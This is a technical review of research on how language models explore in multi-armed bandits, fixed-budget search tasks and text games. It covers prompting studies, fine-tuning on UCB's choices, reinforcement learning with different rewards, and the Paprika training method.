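Even after trying every arm, a player has to interpret the results correctly. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* For exploitation, they gave models a history with the same number of payouts from each of five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the histories got longer and the top two averages got closer. GPT-5-mini answered every puzzle correctly. GPT-4's trouble with the original bandit was therefore probably due in part to difficulty reading a raw list of ones and zeros, which newer models don't share.

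In harder puzzles, the best arm depended on numbers that the model saw before choosing. GPT-5 models beat GPT-4 models of similar size. GPT-4 beat even GPT-5.2 when it could run its own code, but this raised the cost of the experiment from a few dollars to about $70 and the time from five minutes to more than six hours. Another version described the situations and actions in words and had nonlinear payouts. In that version, a simple linear regression found the best action about 70% of the time and beat GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o in every setup.

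To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked models to pick a few promising candidates from a very large set, then ran UCB on those candidates for 1,000 rounds. In one task, the models chose from 1,682 films to recommend to a particular user. Ten films picked by Mistral 7B, a small open model, earned 735 points on average, against 570 for ten random films. The models also did well at suggesting titles for research papers and answers to open-ended questions. In all of these tasks, the model made its suggestions from general knowledge before it saw any payout, and UCB then adapted to the payouts. Doing well at them therefore doesn't show that a model would keep trying the best arm of a bandit after two unlucky pulls.

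### Searching on a fixed budget

Bandits reward a player for every pull, so exploring has a cost. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, removed most of that cost. In their tasks only the best result found within a fixed number of queries counts, so a wasted query loses nothing but itself. They added traps that are easy to find and hard to improve on:

- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by asking for its value at chosen points. One narrow peak has a height of 20, and seven others reach at most 5.
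- In TreeSearch, it moves outward through a tree of hidden rewards. Some branches pay well early and then level off, while others start low and climb.
- In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 switches to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition on four switches.

They compared ten model setups with programs a few lines long. For HillSearch, the program spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the curve and the rest near the best point so far. These are average scores with 48 queries, as a share of the maximum:

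| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

No setup matched the simple program on any task, and longer reasoning made GPT-5-mini worse. The full GPT-5 ran only with minimal reasoning, so the results don't show what it could do with more. In the games the researchers examined closely, Qwen2.5-7B queried points around a low peak, followed a poor branch to its end, or changed a few switches at a time. Changing a few switches at a time works poorly in MaxSatSearch, where the score can't exceed a third unless a setting meets the big condition. A random setting meets it one time in 16, so 36 random settings would include one that does about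 nine times in ten.

The programs had an advantage because their writers knew about the traps. A player who expected an ordinary smooth curve might sensibly spend more queries near the first good peak. Not knowing about the traps less easily explains the results of a further experiment, in which the researchers split the 48 queries among two, three or four separate games on the same hidden problem and kept the best result. Splitting can't help an ideal player, who could make the same queries in a single game with more information to guide them, but it usually helped the models. With four games of 12 queries, GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning went from 0.48 to 0.96 on HillSearch. GPT-5 went from 0.63 to 0.94 on TreeSearch, but gained almost nothing on the other two tasks.

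Splitting one long game into shorter ones helps when extra queries add little to a game already under way. If one long game succeeds 30% of the time and a game of half the length succeeds 20% of the time, two short games have a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of at least one success. A fresh start also clears the context. The researchers tried a milder version of this with Qwen2.5-7B by replacing the transcript at intervals with a summary, and its HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to as much as 0.62. However, the summary also guided the search, because it listed the unexplored stretches of the curve and included a question about whether the search was stuck.

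### Saying "explore" and staying close to home

Chemists face similar searches when they look for a good catalyst or reaction recipe. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven sets of published results. One set covers 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. The model chose five combinations at a time for ten rounds, and a program looked up the outcomes. For comparison, they ran statistical methods that predict the result of each untested combination, estimate how uncertain that prediction is and apply rules such as UCB. On average, no model setup matched the best statistical method, although the models did better on two of the seven sets.

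The models' written reasoning mentioned exploring 92% of the time. To test whether their choices matched, Akke and colleagues had another language model rate how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore, then compared the ratings with the combinations the models went on to choose. The ratings did not correlate with how rare the chosen ingredients were or how far the new combinations were from earlier ones, and they correlated only weakly with how many new options the combinations covered. The models mostly proposed close variants of combinations already in their context. Only one of the statistical methods stayed closer to earlier combinations, and it works by changing a single ingredient of the best combination so far. Reasoning made the models' proposals even more similar to earlier combinations.

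The researchers call this context-stickiness and tested it by removing the history of past results from the prompt. With the history still there, a tool that ran the statistical method and suggested combinations moved the models' choices about halfway to those of the methods that seek out uncertainty. When the researchers kept the tool but removed the history, the choices became about as exploratory as Thompson sampling and matched the models' stated intentions better, but the models' scores didn't reliably improve. A model without the history has to rely on the tool, so part of the change could simply reflect the tool's suggestions, which may already be exploratory. The researchers think the closer match between intention and choice suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

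They attribute the failure to a lack of competence, because telling the models to explore changed none of their measures. In a three-armed bandit task, however, *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that models tried clearly more arms when warned about misleading names and told to explore. A model can follow that instruction with three buttons by pressing one it hasn't pressed, but with 1,728 combinations it has to work out where the untested regions are.

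### Names, signs and summaries

Austin and colleagues were mainly interested in what the buttons are called. Their three arms paid 75, 50 and 25, in the simplest version without any noise, so one pull of each was enough to identify the best. They named the arms with random strings, with ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", with flattering and unflattering adjectives, or with descriptions such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". Then they swapped the names of the best and worst arms. The table has the regret for a task about recommending clothes, on a scale from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst:

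| Player | Rank names, correct | Rank names, swapped | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| UCB | 0.15 | not applicable | 0.15 |

With the names swapped, OLMo chose the worst arm almost every time. A name is some evidence, so it is reasonable to start with the arm called "Highest", but unreasonable never to check the other two when each check takes only one round. Gemini was much harder to mislead, but its regret rose from 0.07 to 0.56 when the researchers swapped names that described clothes. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences in these figures mean little.

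Models also explored considerably more when the payouts were negative, unless they were already trying everything. Subtracting 100 from each payout gave −25, −50 and −75 without changing the game or its best arm. Austin and colleagues suggest that models have learned from their training text that a positive number means things are going well. Schmied and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity. When they labelled ten arms with numbers instead of colours, the largest Gemma model tried almost 90% of them instead of 65%. How much a model explores in one wording of a game is therefore a poor guide to how much it will explore in another.

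The prompt features that got GPT-4 to explore in 2024 don't always work. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model passed each arithmetic question to one of two other agents. Agent A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and agent B with probability 0.5. The prompt contained each agent's attempt count and success rate, a remark that an agent with few attempts might deserve more, and a request to reason carefully. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 games of 50 questions. All three tended to send almost every question to the same agent, and in many games it was B, the less accurate agent.

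With such a small gap, some of those mistakes are unavoidable. If a player sends 25 questions to each agent, the worse one will have the better record roughly one time in four. A player who sticks with B for a whole game also gets only five fewer correct answers on average. The mistakes are clearer in the researchers' other settings. When A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%, Qwen2.5-7B still often sent nearly everything to A. GPT-5 spread its questions more widely than the other two models in several settings, but often settled on one agent early.

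They also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could follow a good rule if it had one. When the two agents had success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the model favoured the worse one at the end of 50% of games. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt cut this to 23%, and supplying the computed UCB scores cut it to zero. For this model, much of the difficulty was in doing the calculation. The large Gemma model, by contrast, usually calculated correctly and then ignored the result. Two models can thus commit early for different reasons, and counting their choices wouldn't reveal the difference.

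### Games with unknown rules

Newer models have improved very quickly on at least one test that requires exploration, ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). The bandit and search results above come from older models, so they don't show that current models can't explore.

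The score alone isn't enough to identify the training that produced it, because better perception and reasoning would help a model in these games, and so would reinforcement fine-tuning on other interactive tasks. The same model's score also differed by 30 points between the two setups, so performance can depend heavily on the setup, as GPT-4's did on the prompt. Tests of finished models measure behaviour under particular conditions. To find out whether a kind of training improves exploration, researchers have to start from one model, change its training and compare the results on the same tasks.

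## Training on bandits, where good strategies are known

Bandits suit such comparisons because researchers can check each of a trained model's choices. UCB needs only the history of pulls and rewards, so a program can give it the same history the model saw and check whether both pick the same arm. In richer tasks, researchers usually can't compute the best next action, so they can only count successes. The logarithmic growth of UCB's regret is also the slowest that any algorithm can achieve in the long run, a classic result that *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) restates.

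They also know each arm's true average, so they can measure regret without the luck of individual payouts. But total regret doesn't show when the mistakes happened. On the five-armed bandit from the background section, one player could reach a regret of 6 by pulling worse arms thirty times early on while finding the best one. Another could reach it by abandoning the best arm thirty rounds before the end, and only this player would keep accumulating regret if the game went on.

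### Copying UCB's choices

The simplest way to use a known algorithm is to generate training data with it. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of two Gemini models in their tests, on UCB's choices in 50 recorded games. They did this once with an easy bandit (five arms, a gap of 0.5, 300 rounds) and once with a hard one (20 arms, a gap of 0.2, 1,000 rounds). The model learned from 15,000 choices for the easy bandit and 50,000 for the hard one.

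The tests covered 16 kinds of bandit, which differed in the number of arms, the type and difficulty of the payouts, and the names of the arms. Games lasted 200 rounds with few arms and 1,000 with many. The paper gives these lengths for 10 and 30 arms, although its bandits have 5 and 20. Each player had 30 runs on each kind. A player's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other players in which it earned significantly more, so ties don't count as wins.

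| Player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, raw history | 27.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, summary for each arm | 34.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, summary for each arm | 60.0% |
| Flash, fine-tuned on UCB's easy games | 54.5% |
| Flash, fine-tuned on UCB's hard games | 65.6% |
| UCB | 90.6% |

After fine-tuning, the smaller model outperformed the larger one, though both did far worse than UCB. Fine-tuning also helped on bandits with more arms than those in training. On hard bandits with 20 arms, a model trained only to copy five-armed games had a win rate of 48.4%, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model with a summary.

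Win rates don't reveal whether a model sometimes abandons the best arm, so Nie and colleagues also fitted a curve to regret over time:

$$f(T) = \frac{\lambda\,(\ln T)^{\alpha}}{\Delta} + \beta T + c.$$

Here Δ is the gap between the two best arms, and λ, α, β and c are fitted constants. Regret growth slows over time if β is zero, but a positive β means the player keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. In these fits, regret growth slowed for the fine-tuned Flash model but stayed steady for the much smaller Gemma models with nearly every method. But a fit like this can miss rare failures. If 5% of runs get stuck on an arm that is 0.2 worse than the best, β is only 0.01, which adds 10 to the average regret over 1,000 rounds.

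The form of the history mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning on raw lists of pulls and payouts gave the 65.6% in the table, but fine-tuning on histories condensed into a few figures per arm gave 28.3%, about the same as no training. Condensed histories helped in a harder task, where the model recommended films to users with different tastes. A fine-tuned Flash model won 28.6% of comparisons there with a raw history, and 89.3% when the prompt also gave each film's estimated reward and exploration bonus. A version of UCB for such tasks computed those figures, and it won 96.4% itself. The model only had to add the two numbers for each film and pick the largest sum. The untrained model won 46.4% with the same help, so much of what training added was skill in using UCB's calculations.

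Schmied and colleagues also trained a model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to copy UCB, but with far more data. After training on 32,000 games of 50 rounds each, or 1.6 million choices, its regret came close to UCB's on bandits with ten arms. This worked whether the examples contained only UCB's choices or also included a written calculation. Copying therefore reliably produces good play on bandits like those in the training data, provided there is already an algorithm to copy.

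### Reinforcing the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues used no such teacher in their main experiments. In each round, the model read the recent history, wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning and an action, and received a reward. A PPO-style update then made that reasoning and action more or less likely, depending on the rewards from that round to the end of the game. The model lost 5 points whenever its answer named no valid arm. The researchers trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 for 30,000 updates on games of 50 rounds, drawn from a pool of 512 bandits to keep the models from memorizing the rewards.

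Regret fell for both models with 5, 10 and 20 arms, and the smaller model moved closer to UCB and the larger models. With ten arms, the smaller model tried about four before training and about one more afterwards, though the number fell during the first 10,000 updates before it rose. The initial drop fits the two-arm argument from the theory section, that trying an unfamiliar arm lowers reward until the model learns to act on the result, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. The smaller model also copied frequent actions less. When an action was repeated up to ten times in the context, the share of copied choices fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high after many repetitions.

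About half the arms still went untried, so the researchers tested ways to encourage exploration, including occasional random choices, summaries of the history and asking the model to correct its own answer. One of the simplest and most effective was to give the model an extra reward of 1 during training whenever it chose an arm for the first time. This raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70% and brought regret closer to UCB's. The arms' true averages lay between 0 and 1, so the bonus roughly makes up for the reward lost by pulling even the worst arm once. The bonus applies only to the first pull, so it doesn't reward returning to an arm after a bad start, which UCB also does.

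Written reasoning was essential to these gains. Without it, the trained 2-billion-parameter model barely matched the untrained one with reasoning. Doubling the limit to 512 tokens per round let the smaller model match the trained 9-billion-parameter model, but a 50-round game then takes about 25,000 tokens, which slows training.

The same method raised the small model's average score at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden payouts, so getting better at discovering them can't explain this gain. Some of the gain on bandits may likewise come from better use of information already in the context, such as more consistently choosing the best arm tried so far.

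### Keeping the runs with the lowest regret

Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, used the known averages to select training examples. Their method has the model play the same bandit several times, computes the regret of each run, and keeps the few with the lowest regret. It then fine-tunes the model to reproduce those runs, including the reasoning, and repeats the process with the updated model. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) had earlier proposed training models to minimize regret directly. Direct minimization is harder with a language model because it makes decisions by sampling one token after another. Selecting whole runs avoids this difficulty.

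They trained Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini on games with three arms and 25 rounds. GPT-4o mini's games came with short stories, such as a start-up choosing between pricing plans, but the payouts were unrelated to the story. The researchers fitted regret to t^β, where a β of 1 means that regret grows steadily and a lower β means that its growth slows. They tested Gemma and Qwen on payouts from a different distribution than in training.

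| Model and test length | Exponent before and after | UCB's exponent | Worst regret before and after | UCB's worst regret | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 50 rounds | 0.76, 0.68 | 0.61 | 195, 172 | 41 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, 100 rounds | 0.69, 0.59 | 0.58 | 228, 187 | 55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini, 100 rounds | 0.73, 0.70 | 0.81 | 173, 144 | 227 | 0.089 |

The changes in final regret were all in the right direction, but the evidence is weak. For Gemma and Qwen, the p-value was 0.28, which means that if training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance in more than a quarter of such experiments. GPT-4o mini's behaviour changed more clearly than its regret. Before training, it kept pulling all three arms about equally often, and afterwards it tried them all early on and then concentrated on fewer. Results were mixed when the arms' averages drifted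 over time. With five arms, the share of runs that missed the best arm at the very end fell from 32% to 18%, but with three arms it rose from 18% to 22%.

Selecting runs by regret can also reward luck. Suppose a run starts with the best of three arms and never tries another. Its regret is zero, so it ranks above every run that explores. With enough runs to choose from, the selected examples would all look like this. Since none of them would show a player starting with a bad arm and leaving it, a model that copied them could learn to repeat its first choice whatever happens, which is right one time in three.

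Park and colleagues prove that, for a very simple network and an unlimited number of runs, their method produces a known algorithm with good guarantees. But the proof covers a different game, in which the player sees every arm's reward after each round and so doesn't need to explore. In their bandit experiments, suffix failures became less common in the early rounds, so the method hadn't simply taught the models to repeat their first choice.

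### Three rewards for the same game

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 in several ways on the same bandits, then compared the results and examined what the models had learned. One set of models trained on five-armed Gaussian bandits, where the arms' true averages come from a normal distribution around 0 and payouts vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. Another set trained on Bernoulli bandits, where each arm pays 1 with a probability between 0 and 1, and otherwise pays 0. Neither set trained on the bandit from the background section, where the best arm pays with probability 0.6 and the rest with 0.4, because a model could learn to try arms in turn until one averages above 0.5.

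Training games lasted 50 rounds. In each round the model read the number of pulls and average reward for each arm, reasoned in writing and named an arm. PPO then used one of three rewards:

- The payout itself. This is noisy, since an arm that averages 0.3 will pay more than one that averages 1.2 about one time in four.
- A score based on regret, (μ_chosen − μ_worst)/(μ* − μ_worst), where each μ is an arm's true average. If the averages run from −0.8 to 1.2, choosing an arm that averages 0.3 always earns 0.55.
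- Agreement with UCB, which earns 1 if UCB would have chosen the same arm from the same history and 0 otherwise.

The regret reward uses the arms' true averages, which only the trainer knows, but the trained model doesn't need them to play. The agreement reward uses no hidden information, because UCB chooses from the same history that the model has read. The agreement reward also makes it easier to tell which choices were good, because UCB's choice already accounts for the value of information. Chen and colleagues could therefore score each round separately. With the other two rewards, a choice's score also includes rewards from later rounds, discounted by 5% per round.

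For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on about 33,000 of UCB's choices, each with a written calculation. The tests lasted 300 rounds, six times as long as the training games. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained and tested on Gaussian bandits, over 64 runs:

| Player | Best arm chosen | Average reward, first 50 rounds | Average reward, 300 rounds | Suffix failures from round 150 |
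|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0% |
| Trained on payouts | 79.8% | 0.81 | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| Trained on regret | 81.1% | 0.84 | 1.01 | 6.2% |
| Trained on agreement with UCB | 85.7% | 0.92 | 1.05 | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuned on UCB's calculations | 81.3% | 0.92 | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 0.91 | 1.04 | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 78.5% | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Greedy | 71.7% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 25.0% |

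*DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on improving exploration without training, treats UCB and Thompson sampling as natural upper bounds because of their guarantees. However, the model rewarded for agreeing with UCB chose the best arm more often than UCB did, even though it abandoned that arm in six of 64 runs, compared with three for UCB. If the model hardly ever chose the best arm in those six runs, it must have chosen it about 95% of the time in the other 58. The same assumption gives about 85% for UCB in its 61 successful runs.

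The comparison with UCB rests on six failures against three, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between six and the untrained model's zero is less likely to be chance. If both models failed equally often, a difference that large would arise only about 3% of the time. The untrained model avoided suffix failures by never settling on one arm. It took the arm with the best average in only 65% of rounds and earned far less than any trained model. Failures also differ in how much reward they lose, since a run that settles on an arm almost as good as the best still counts as a failure.

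Whether training made the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model fail more often depended on the reward. The model failed in 12.5% of runs before training. Training on agreement with UCB raised this to 17.2%, while training on payouts lowered it to 7.8% and training on regret to 1.6%. The models trained on payouts and regret still explored poorly, choosing the best arm only 49% and 57% of the time, respectively. The smaller model learned much more from UCB, through either the agreement reward or fine-tuning on UCB's calculations, than from payouts or regret.

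### Transfer between kinds of payout

All the trained 7-billion-parameter models kept improving past round 50, and on bandits with ten arms they did much better than the untrained model, which committed early to poor arms. The trained models differed more when they were trained on Gaussian arms and tested on Bernoulli arms, or the reverse. Those trained on payouts or regret had more very bad runs on the unfamiliar type. The agreement-trained model transferred well in both directions, while the model fine-tuned on UCB's calculations transferred only from Gaussian to Bernoulli.

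In the reverse direction, from Bernoulli to Gaussian bandits, the failure came from arithmetic. Bernoulli payouts are never negative, and after fine-tuning on them the model often made mistakes adding negative numbers. It then often ignored its own results, much as the large Gemma model had. On one Gaussian bandit, 78% of its choices differed from the arm it had just scored highest. This rate rose to 89% when Chen and colleagues lowered every arm's average by 1, and fell to 44% when they raised the averages by 1. UCB's rule is the same for any payouts, but the model had learned to carry it out only on the kind of numbers it was trained on.

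None of the training prepared the models for much noisier payouts. When the researchers made payouts vary more without widening the gaps between the arms' true averages, early results became less reliable and the models' greedy habits did more harm. The payout-trained model had a slight advantage under these conditions. Models can therefore appear to transfer well to more arms or longer games as long as each payout is about as informative as it was in training.

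### The formula the model wrote for itself

The agreement reward says nothing about how to reason, so the model had to find its own way to match UCB's choices. In 98% of its written reasoning, the Gaussian-trained model used a formula that looks like UCB's but differs in one place:

$$\text{UCB: } Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{Learned: } Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{N}}$$

Q is the arm's average reward so far, and C is the constant written as α in the background section. As before, N is the number of times the arm has been pulled and t is the number of rounds. UCB's bonus for an arm grows while the player pulls other arms, because t keeps increasing. The learned bonus depends only on the arm's own pulls, so it doesn't change until the player pulls that arm again.

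The table describes a game with two arms, in which one arm is pulled twice and then ignored while the leading arm gets all the remaining pulls. It uses C = 0.5 for UCB, as in the experiment, and C = 1 for the learned formula, as in the reasoning quoted in the paper.

| Round | UCB bonus, neglected arm | UCB bonus, leading arm | Learned bonus, neglected arm | Learned bonus, leading arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
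| 10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.31 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |

The neglected arm gets another pull only if its average trails the leading arm's by less than the difference between their bonuses. Suppose its two pulls averaged 0.2 while the leading arm's average stays at 1.0. Under the learned formula, the neglected arm scores 0.94 and the leading arm always scores more than 1.0, so the player never goes back, even if the neglected arm is the better one. Under UCB, the neglected arm's score keeps rising and overtakes the leading arm's at about round 385, after a 300-round test has ended. This helps explain how UCB can have suffix failures in the experiment despite its long-run guarantees.

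The model trained on Bernoulli bandits arrived at a similar formula, with a bonus of C/√N, which also doesn't grow with time. Both models often made arithmetic mistakes, so their choices didn't always match their formulas. In one printed example, the Gaussian-trained model calculated √(ln 3 / 2) as 0.549 instead of 0.74, apparently because it left out the square root. When this model's choice differed from the one its formula gave, it took the greedy option more than 86% of the time.

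Chen and colleagues found the correct formula in reasoning from the first training updates, often with miscalculated logarithms and square roots. They suspect that training penalized the formula for bad choices caused by these arithmetic errors. The prompt may also have contributed, because it listed the number of pulls for each arm but not the total. Using the correct formula meant adding up the pulls first, while the learned version needs only the figures on the arm's own line.

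### Why training favoured greed

Chen and colleagues mainly blame an imbalance in the training data. UCB explores mostly at the start, then increasingly chooses the arm with the best average as its exploration bonuses shrink. A model rewarded for matching UCB's choices can therefore score well by being greedy, and the few choices where exploring matters have little influence on the weights.

Their figures fit this explanation. UCB took the greedy option in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so a player that always took the greedy option would earn most of the agreement reward on those histories. The trained model agreed with UCB in more than 80% of these rounds, which is about what such a player could achieve. The longest training games also ended before the two formulas had diverged much.

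A lack of credit for long-term benefits can't be the whole reason. Rentschler and Roberts list such credit among the conditions for exploration to emerge from reward alone, and too little of it could limit the models trained on payouts or regret, since a reward 20 rounds away counts only about a third as much as an immediate one. But the agreement-trained model immediately got full credit for an exploratory choice, and it still had the most suffix failures among the trained 7-billion-parameter models.

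The imbalance explanation has not been tested directly. Chen and colleagues propose giving informative or surprising experiences more weight in training, but they didn't try it. The closest evidence comes from Schmied and colleagues, who found that a bonus for trying untried arms increased exploration. They used a different model and rewarded only the first try of each arm, so their result doesn't show that the same approach would stop a model from abandoning an arm it has already tried.

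Greedy play may also have been the right thing to learn. Over the first 50 rounds, the greedy rule earned 0.91 per round, the same as UCB and well above Thompson sampling's 0.77, even though it abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its runs. By round 300 it was slightly behind UCB, at 1.01 against 1.04. A model trained on payouts in 50-round games therefore had little to gain from exploring more than the greedy rule does, as Zhou and colleagues' argument about short horizons would predict. A developer who wants a model to keep exploring over 300 rounds would have to train it on games where it earns less if it stops exploring early. This defence is weaker for the agreement-trained model, which was rewarded for matching UCB's choices regardless of their payouts.

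In all of these tests, Chen and colleagues gave the models a summary of each arm, so the models didn't have to count pulls or work out averages from a long list, which had been part of the difficulty for GPT-4. The learned formula therefore shows what a model can do with an arm's record after a program has summarized it. Schmied and colleagues gave their models the rounds one by one, as did Park and colleagues, who found that models trained on summaries were more prone to overfitting.

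## Training on many information-gathering games: Paprika

Most tasks have no algorithm like UCB to copy. For example, nobody has worked out the best sequence of questions for diagnosing a broken refrigerator over the phone. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had the model generate its own examples instead. Their method, Paprika, has a model play thousands of games many times each, then trains it to prefer its quick wins to its failures and slow wins. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They hoped that enough different games would teach the model a way of gathering information that also works in games it hasn't trained on.

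### Ten kinds of game

The games are all in text and fall into ten groups. Within a group the rules stay the same and the hidden facts change.

| Group | The model's task | Turns | Environment | Training instances | Test instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | Find a topic with yes-or-no questions | 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 1,499 | 367 |
| Guess my city | Find a city with open questions | 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 185 |
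| Customer service | Find the cause of a customer's problem | 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 628 | 200 |
| Murder mystery | Investigate and name the culprit | 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 203 | 50 |
| Wordle | Find a five-letter word | 6 | Program | 1,515 | 800 |
| Cellular automata | Infer the rule that changes one row of 0s and 1s into another | 6 | Program | 1,000 | 500 |
| Mastermind | Find a four-digit code | 12 | Program | 1,000 | 500 |
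| Battleship | Sink three hidden ships | 20 | Program | 1,000 | 200 |
| Minesweeper | Reveal every cell that has no mine | 20 | Program | 1,000 | 200 |
| Best-arm selection | Pull arms 20 times, then name the best | 21 | Program | 81 | 1 |

In four groups, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, is given the hidden facts and plays the other side. For example, it might play a customer whose refrigerator keeps beeping because the door is ajar, and be told not to reveal the cause. Programs run the other six groups, including Wordle, for which the researchers first tried GPT-4o-mini but found its feedback on guesses unreliable. In the program-run games, the model writes out its reasoning before each action and must put the action between fixed tags, and it loses the game if it makes one formatting mistake.

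The bandit differs from those in earlier experiments because only the final answer counts, not the pulls. The best arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and no other arm gives a reward with a probability above 0.4. Tajwar and colleagues chose this version because regret hardly differs between models over 20 rounds, and longer games with written reasoning took too much computing power.

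A language model that simulates the environment can also record false wins. GPT-4o-mini sometimes marked a game of twenty questions as won when the player had not named the topic. In one game of guess my city, it rejected a guess of Santiago de Cuba and then gave the answer as Camagüey. The researchers therefore used a second conversation with GPT-4o-mini to check each turn, and threw out wins that it rejected. When they read 200 successful attempts themselves, they found three false ones, or 1.5%, though with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be about 4%. The larger GPT-4o made fewer such mistakes but was too expensive to use throughout.

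### From attempts to training pairs

The method needs attempts that differ from one another, so the researchers sampled Llama's responses at a temperature of 1.5. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. High temperatures soon produce nonsense, so the researchers also used min-p sampling, which rules out any token less than 30% as likely as the most likely one. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, any token with a probability of at least 0.15 can be chosen. If it has a probability of 0.9, the other tokens share only 0.1, so none can reach the cutoff of 0.27. This lets the text vary where the model is undecided while keeping it coherent where the model is nearly sure.

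Llama made 20 attempts at each training instance, or 100 in Mastermind, where it rarely won. The researchers used fewer than a tenth of the roughly 250,000 attempts. They first trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on 17,181 successful attempts, more than half of them from twenty questions and guess my city. They then trained it on 5,260 pairs of attempts, with at most one pair per instance. The preferred attempt in each pair was the win with the fewest turns. The rejected one was picked at random from the failures and the much slower wins, because always picking the worst attempt gave less varied data and poorer results.

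Two printed games with the secret "prime numbers" illustrate such a pair, although the quick one comes from the trained model and real pairs come entirely from the untrained one. In the quick game, the model first asks whether the concept exists in the physical world, and the answer is no. It then asks about abstract ideas, fields of study, mathematics, fundamental concepts, numbers and whole numbers, gets a yes each time, and names prime numbers on the eighth turn. In the slow game, the model first asks whether the concept exists in the "real world", and GPT-4o-mini answers yes. The model then asks about things that fit in a hand, living things, landforms, the weather, the sky and rocks, and runs out of turns.

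Training compares the two games as wholes. Let a_t be what the model wrote in turn t and h_t everything before it, including the answers. For the quick game, marked w, the quantity

$$W = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)}$$

measures how much more likely the model's own text is under the current weights than under the initial model. L is the same sum for the slow game. The second stage reduces

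$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(W-L)\big)\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid h_t^w),$$

where n is the number of tokens the model wrote in the quick game and α is 1. The first part is the DPO loss from the background section, extended over many turns. The sums leave out the probabilities of GPT-4o-mini's answers.

The second part is the supervised term, and an example shows why the researchers added it. If β = 0.1 and W and L both start at 0, the DPO loss starts at 0.69. If training then raises W to 5 and lowers L to −15, the loss falls to 0.13. It falls to the same value if W drops to −5 and L to −25, even though the good game is now about 150 times less likely than it was at the start. If the model wrote 200 tokens in that game, the supervised term lowers the total loss by 0.025 in the first case and raises it by 0.025 in the second, so training favours the first.

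As with GRPO, training can credit or blame the wrong questions. The slow game went wrong mostly because its first question was vague and the answer debatable, but the loss makes all of its questions less likely. In another printed game, the trained model found "orca" in nine turns despite asking whether the animal was a shark after learning that it was a mammal. A pair containing that game would reinforce the shark question along with the good ones. Many of these errors should average out over thousands of pairs, but rewarding individual questions addresses the problem more directly.

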